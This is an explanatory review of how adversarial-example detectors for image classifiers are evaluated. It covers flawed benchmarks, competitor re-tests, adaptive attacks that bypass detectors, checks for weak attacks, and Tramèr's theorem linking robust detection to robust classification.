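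One way to catch such errors is to check for impossible patterns. An attacker with a larger budget can always make the smaller change instead, so a larger budget should never lower the success rate. In DEEPSEC, an MNIST attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with 0.2. Another way is to compare each new implementation with an existing one before using it. Correct public versions of all five methods already existed, according to Carlini, but DEEPSEC did not compare its own versions with them.

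### Whether the code still runs

That safeguard requires working code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the published code of 211 papers on defences against adversarial examples, chosen partly for variety. After spending a few hours on each, they got the code working for 46 (22%). Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and they stress that such a failure doesn't make a paper wrong. The sample covers all kinds of defence, so the share for detectors alone could differ.

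Without usable code, re-testers have to rebuild a detector from its description, as Carlini and Wagner did for Grosse's and Gong's networks. A poor result may then be due to the rebuilding. This may have happened with Metzen's detector, which Carlini and Wagner had trouble training.

The need for code also affects which detectors are re-tested. Aldahdooh and colleagues chose eight that were popular and had public code. The results for these eight may not be typical of detectors without public code.

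### Rivals re-run by a competitor

Most re-tests of a detector appear in papers that introduce a new one. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, up or down according to a secret key. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds an image's nearest neighbours twice, once among the rounded images and once in the classifier's activations, and uses a support vector machine to assess how much the two sets of neighbours differ.

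They compared it with the Mahalanobis detector, feature squeezing, MagNet and MetaAdvDet, which is designed to learn a new attack from very few examples. In the cross-attack test, they trained on FGSM and PGD images and tested on four other attacks. In the cross-network test, they trained on attacks against a ResNet18 and tested on attacks prepared on a different network, FourierNet. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy in the cross-attack test, then the cross-network test.

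| Attack | New detector | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis | MagNet | MetaAdvDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 97.5 / 95 | 90 / 73.5 | 71 / 54 | 60 / 50 | 49.5 / 50 |
| Square | 93.5 / 87 | 94.5 / 77 | 88 / 51 | 45 / 52 | 48.5 / 49 |
| Spatial | 95.5 / 94 | 92.5 / 74 | 86 / 64 | 48 / 53 | 49 / 49 |
| Patch | 95 / 96 | 89.5 / 72.5 | 91 / 57 | 45 / 49 | 49 / 47 |

The spatial attack rotates and shifts the image, and the patch attack pastes a small square onto it. When the network changed, the new detector lost about 2 points on average, while feature squeezing lost 17 and Mahalanobis lost 28. Taken at face value, the new detector's transfer is excellent. These figures are direct evidence about the new detector but much weaker evidence about the other two, because a competitor chose how to run them.

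Kaul and colleagues ran each rival detector with one fixed configuration, for instance feature squeezing with only one of its usual squeezers. For their own detector, they searched over 36 combinations of neighbourhood settings and 48 settings of the support vector machine. In their sensitivity test, the new detector's accuracy was 97.9% with 8 local neighbours but 86.2% with 10. With 7 global reference points instead of 3, it was 83.5%. If someone else had tested the detector with a single guess at its settings, its accuracy could have been more than 10 points lower.

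The thresholds also put the other detectors at a disadvantage. If the test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the accuracies and detection rates published for the main CIFAR-10 comparison imply that feature squeezing wrongly flagged about 21% of clean images, MagNet 26% and the new detector 2%. With 21% false positives, accuracy can't exceed 89.5% even if the detector catches every attack. Feature squeezing caught 98.2% of images attacked with Square, more than the new detector's 96.7%, but its accuracy was 88.5% against 97.6%. A threshold that flagged fewer images would have missed more attacks but probably still raised its accuracy.

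On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy was exactly 50% on all six attacks because it flagged every image, clean or attacked. Its AUCs were also close to 50%, so a different threshold would have helped little. In another test, on a vision transformer and a recent attack called AdvAD, its accuracy was 52.6% but its AUC was 88%. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, a well-chosen threshold would have given an accuracy of about 80%.

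The rivals' scores also vary within the paper by more than the margins between detectors. Feature squeezing caught 57% of patch attacks with 21% false positives in the main comparison, and 89% with about 10% false positives in the cross-attack test. Different patches or images might explain this. A different threshold can't, because raising it to reduce false positives wouldn't catch more of the same attacks. MagNet's accuracy on Square is 44.4% in one table and 91.9% in another. The higher figure doesn't fit a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, because MagNet detected only 1% of Square attacks in the same experiments, which would limit its accuracy to about 50%.

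The cross-attack and cross-network tests leave out the strongest competing detectors, EA and the recent Be Your Own Neighborhood. EA, which applies several perturbations to each image, was usually second best in the paper's other tests, with accuracies between 89.5% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10. Kaul and colleagues had to rebuild Be Your Own Neighborhood from its description because it had no public code.

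Kaul and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues both tested MagNet against PGD on CIFAR-10. Kaul and colleagues found that it caught 88% of attacks at about 26% false positives, while Aldahdooh and colleagues, using a budget of 8/255, found that it caught 0.6% at 0.8% false positives. If MagNet's scores for clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal spread, tightening the threshold to allow only 0.8% false positives would cut the 88% to about 27%. The threshold therefore explains most of the difference, and the rest must come from the autoencoders, the classifier or the attack. Kaul and colleagues had the better version of MagNet, even though their own detector competes with it.

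When researchers compare their own detector with earlier ones, the results are most convincing where an earlier one wins. In Kaul and colleagues' cross-attack test, feature squeezing beat their new detector on the Square attack, by 94.5% to 93.5%, although they had no reason to tune feature squeezing for that result.

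## Attackers who know the detector

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker ignored the detector. A test of this kind can show that a detector is weak, but it can't show that one is strong. Someone who knows about the detector can still run every attack that an unaware attacker would run, and can also design new ones. Write $S(a)$ for the share of images on which attack $a$ fools the classifier and escapes the detector. An informed attacker picks the best attack available, so

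$$S_{\text{informed}} = \max_a S(a) \ge S(a_0)$$

for any attack $a_0$ that a paper happens to test. If PGD gets past the classifier and the detector on 2% of images, an informed attacker succeeds on at least 2%, and possibly on all of them. A published detection rate is therefore only an upper bound on security.

The same inequality applies when $a_0$ is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while its designer has to show that no attack works. When an adaptive attack fails, we can't tell from the failure rate alone whether the detector is good or the attack is bad.

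### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Some had already failed against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. For the others, a useful measure is how much more the attacker had to change the image. The table gives the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images when the attacker knew everything about the detector.

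| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Grosse's network | 2.26 | under 5% more than with no detector |
| Gong's network | 2.31 | under 5% more than with no detector |
| Metzen's network | not reported | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | fails even against unaware attackers |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |

Metzen's network raised the distance on CIFAR-10 by 34%, but only to 0.227. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that changes each one by about 1/255. Blurring the image before classifying it didn't increase the distance. Keeping only 25 principal components of each digit made one small network nearly three times as hard to fool, but an ordinary convolutional network with no protection was even harder to fool.

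Dropout uncertainty was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner describe as not completely broken. Their first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. After they changed the attack's loss function, 98% evaded the detector. On MNIST, the changes to the images were nearly large enough for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, the required distance rose about fivefold, by their estimate, to 1.1, but the changes stayed invisible. Spread evenly over the image, that distance is about 5/255 per value, less than the usual budget of 8/255.

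Had they stopped after the first attempt, dropout would have gone into the record as a detector that catches most adaptive attacks.

### LID's adaptive test

Ma and colleagues modified the C&W attack to produce a low LID as well as a wrong label, and ran it on 1,000 clean images. Against a detector that used LID at a single layer, the attack failed 100% of the time on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN. The full detector, which used every layer, caught all the attacks. They concluded that, unlike with kernel density, adding LID to the attacker's goal doesn't make detection any harder.

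The C&W attack has no limit on how much it may change an image, so it could replace a photograph of a dog with an ordinary photograph of a cat. The network would classify the new image as a cat, which counts as an error for an image labelled "dog", and the LID detector would not flag it. Practically every image can therefore be changed in a way that fools the network and passes the detector, and the attack's success rate of less than 5% was a warning sign that it was searching badly. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the LID formula's use of nearest neighbours. Which images count as nearest changes as the attacked image changes, so a gradient computed for the current neighbours is a poor guide to the next change.

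They then beat the detector without targeting it, using high-confidence adversarial examples made from the classifier alone with a maximum perturbation of 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and LID flagged only 3% of the attacked images, compared with 2% of unmodified ones. If the scores for attacked and unmodified images are normally distributed with equal spread, these rates imply an AUC of about 55%.

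So an attacker who knew nothing about LID did far better than one who knew everything about it. A competent informed attack can't do worse than an uninformed one, because the informed attacker can submit the same images. Comparing the two would have shown that the informed attack was weak, but Ma and colleagues hadn't tried higher-confidence attacks. Their matched AUCs may be accurate, but they drew the wrong conclusion from a failed attack.

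LID was one of nine defences from a 2018 conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven of the nine appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or misleading, and better attacks defeated six completely and one partially. The paper lists three signs that an attack has gone wrong, in addition to the two visible in LID's case: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses, or allowing larger perturbations doesn't raise the success rate.

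### Adaptive tests become standard, and still fail

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of papers that included an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, although most had come with adaptive tests of their own.

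Five of the thirteen defenses include a detection step. Two of these compare the classifier's output on an image with its output after adding random noise. Under attack, one had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and the other had less than 1% and flagged none of the attacks. Accuracy here counts an attack as stopped if the system either rejects the image or labels it correctly. A third, based on generative models, had 1% accuracy. The fourth checks speech recordings by comparing the transcript of the first part with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, including one with no limit on the change. Even that one didn't always succeed, which was the same warning sign as with LID. Tramèr and colleagues found an attack that worked every time. It needed a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the unprotected system.

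The fifth detector has a separate checker for each class and consults only the one for the class that the network predicts. Its designers tested it with a sensible adaptive attack, but the attack was too weak because it tried to fool all the checkers at once, which is harder than necessary. An attack on only the relevant checker cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. The accuracy of a variant of the detector that uses only the checkers, without the original classifier, fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

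Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault in those papers was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. During training, the trapdoor detector plants patterns in the network that attract attacks, which then leave a recognisable trace. Dense-layer analysis examines the activations of fully connected layers. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often an attack both produced the intended wrong label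 and escaped detection. The false positive rate is 5% except in the last column.

| Detector | Dataset | Original paper | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, 8/255 | 8/255, with 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
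| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

None of the four detectors caught any attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Even with a threshold that rejected half of all clean images, they caught only a minority of the attacks. By contrast, the trapdoor detector had an AUC of 99.4% against FGSM.

Earlier attacks often wasted much of the change they were allowed to make to an image, for example by making it look extremely clean to the detector while the classifier still labelled it correctly. The designers of the trapdoor and dense-layer detectors confirmed that the new adversarial examples worked. The steganalysis result is a little less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild that detector and used the simpler of its two sets of features.

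### A check for weak attacks

It is better to find out that an attack is too weak before somebody else breaks the detector. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a robustness evaluation to a proof that something is impossible. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem. In the same way, showing that the attack was too weak is enough to reject an evaluation, even if nobody has broken the detector yet.

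For each test image, their check plants an adversarial example, so that one certainly exists, and tests whether the attack can find it.

1. Sample some altered images well inside the perturbation budget and others right at its edge.
2. Keep the network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to give the inner images one label and the edge images another. The new layer must get all of them right.
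3. Run the paper's own attack on the modified network, starting from the clean image. Every edge image is now a valid adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.

An evaluation passes if its attack succeeds on at least 95% of images. Random guessing with a similar number of tries is a baseline, because a check that guessing can pass is a poor test of the attack.

The test needs two versions when the defense includes a detector. In the first, the edge images are ones that the detector accepts, so the attack has to change the label without raising an alarm. But if the detector seldom raises alarms, an attack that ignores it might pass by luck. In the second version, the attack therefore has to find an image that the detector flags. Only an attack that accounts for the detector should pass both.

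Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the check, including those of all three detectors in the sample. One of the detectors, by Yang and colleagues, had not been independently re-tested at the time. They had reported 99% robust accuracy, using an attack that was not designed to evade the detector. That attack scored 26% on the first version of the check and 63% on the second. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that scored 99%, and it reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

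The check is also sometimes wrong. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's errors. The modified network never makes errors on clean images, so the check couldn't reveal this. In the other, the check was too easy, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks also failed the check even though they broke their targets. A failed check is a good reason to distrust an evaluation, but neither a failure nor a pass shows whether the detector is strong.

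### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A detector's claimed robustness can also be checked without an attack. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though possibly one far too slow to run.

Treat the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. Call the system robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and if, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either gives the correct label or rejects. Now build a classifier that never rejects. Given an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered:

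1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come back empty, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

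$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for its label to be correct. The new classifier is therefore right whenever the attacker stays within $\epsilon/2$.

A number line shows why the distance halves. The original image $x$ is at 0, and the system is robust up to a distance of 8. If the attacker moves the image to 4 and the system rejects it, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, where every accepted point has the correct label. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and might return the wrong label of an accepted point beyond 8. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

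Tramèr illustrates the result with a hypothetical CIFAR-10 detector whose claimed robust accuracy is 90% at 8/255. If the claim were true, the theorem would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. A claimed 11-point advance in robust classification would have met with suspicion, and the claim about the detector deserves the same suspicion.

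Tramèr applied this to real papers by adding up each system's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and its ordinary classification error, then subtracting the total from 100%. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, one detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 2. The best classifier managed 10% at that budget. The results of 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier better than the best one known.

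| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |

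Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the designers might not have made so strong a claim. The table shows that their detection rates are implausible as measures of security against every attack within the budget, but it doesn't show that any measurement was wrong.

A modest claim can also be false. Roth and colleagues' detector, one of the two that didn't imply an advance, had a claimed accuracy of at least 66% at 8/255, below the 79% for classifiers at 4/255. Of the two noise-based detectors that Tramèr and colleagues broke, it is the one whose accuracy fell to 0%.

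The theorem's main weakness is that it doesn't account for computing time. Searching every image within $\epsilon/2$ is infeasible for a real neural network, so an efficient robust detector could exist even if no efficient classifier matched it. Tramèr concedes this but doubts that computing power is the main limit on robust classifiers. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the limit is data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. His argument is empirical, and he says that he doesn't know the answer. The proof also requires a true distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because their size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed, which isn't a true distance.

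A detector does have one advantage over a classifier, in that it can withstand perturbations twice as large, though it also rejects some clean images. By the converse theorem, rejecting every image that has another image within $\epsilon/2$ to which the classifier gives a different label turns a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. Systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this pattern closely. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.

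### A verifier trained against informed attackers

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far report more believable results against adaptive attacks. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. During training, an attack repeatedly produces images that fool the classifier and mislead the verifier, and the verifier learns to give them their original labels. In use, the system flags an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system flags about 5% of clean images.

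The attack also uses "activation signatures", sets of up to 256 activations that best separate real members of a class from attacked images made to pass as members. During training, the attack aims to match the signature of the target class, which should make its images more convincing. The finished detector doesn't use the signatures.

The tests covered three datasets, with 1,000 successful attacks in each test and three training runs. The attacker knew the verifier and targeted it directly. The table gives average detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. The first three attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the C&W-style attack had an L2 budget of 3.

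| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (used in training) | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| APGD, which sets its own step size | 38.6% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| C&W-style | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

Against the first three attacks, the AUC was about 80%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors, aiming each attack at that detector's own score. None caught more than 2.4% of the adversarial examples. A simplified Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.55% on CIFAR-10.

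The verifier's protection depends heavily on the type of attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it caught almost none of the C&W-style examples, fewer than a detector that flags 5% of images at random would catch. The attack's budget, an L2 distance of 3, may be part of the reason. On these datasets' 32×32 images, that is about 1.7 times the distance produced by changing every value by 8/255. STL-10 photographs are originally 96×96, and if the experiment kept that size, the same budget would be only about 0.6 times the distance that the 8/255 change produces at that size.

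The experiments that removed one component at a time showed that detection depended on training against an informed attacker. Without it, the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1% in one run. Removing the signatures raised the average AUC from 79% to 83%, though the signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

Tramèr's calculation gives a rough check on whether the result is plausible. On CIFAR-10, the class-specific thresholds let through 57% of PGD attacks and flagged 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier misclassified 7%. Subtracting these from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255, which would imply a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. Existing classifiers do far better. Each attack also aimed at a single wrong label, and an attacker who would accept any wrong label would probably do better.

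### Stopping attackers who don't know

Someone who deploys a detector may not expect to face a worst-case attacker. Many attackers will run a standard program without checking whether a detector is in place. Detection rates from ordinary tests are the relevant figures for these attackers, if the tests cover the attacks and settings they would use. LID's failure on high-confidence examples shows how easily a test can leave out some of those attacks or settings.

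Keeping the detector's details secret can help very little. Carlini and Wagner tested attackers who had to train their own copy of the detector. Against Grosse's network on MNIST, these attackers succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against a network with no detector, and their changes were only 4% larger. Against kernel density detection, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access.

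A detector might also make attacks slower or more difficult. The added computing time is small. The attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust for taking ten seconds to beat instead of one. A better argument for detectors is that beating them takes expertise. Tramèr and colleagues had to study each defence separately, and maintained in 2020 that no automated tool could replace this work. But once one person has done this for a defence, anyone can reuse the code.
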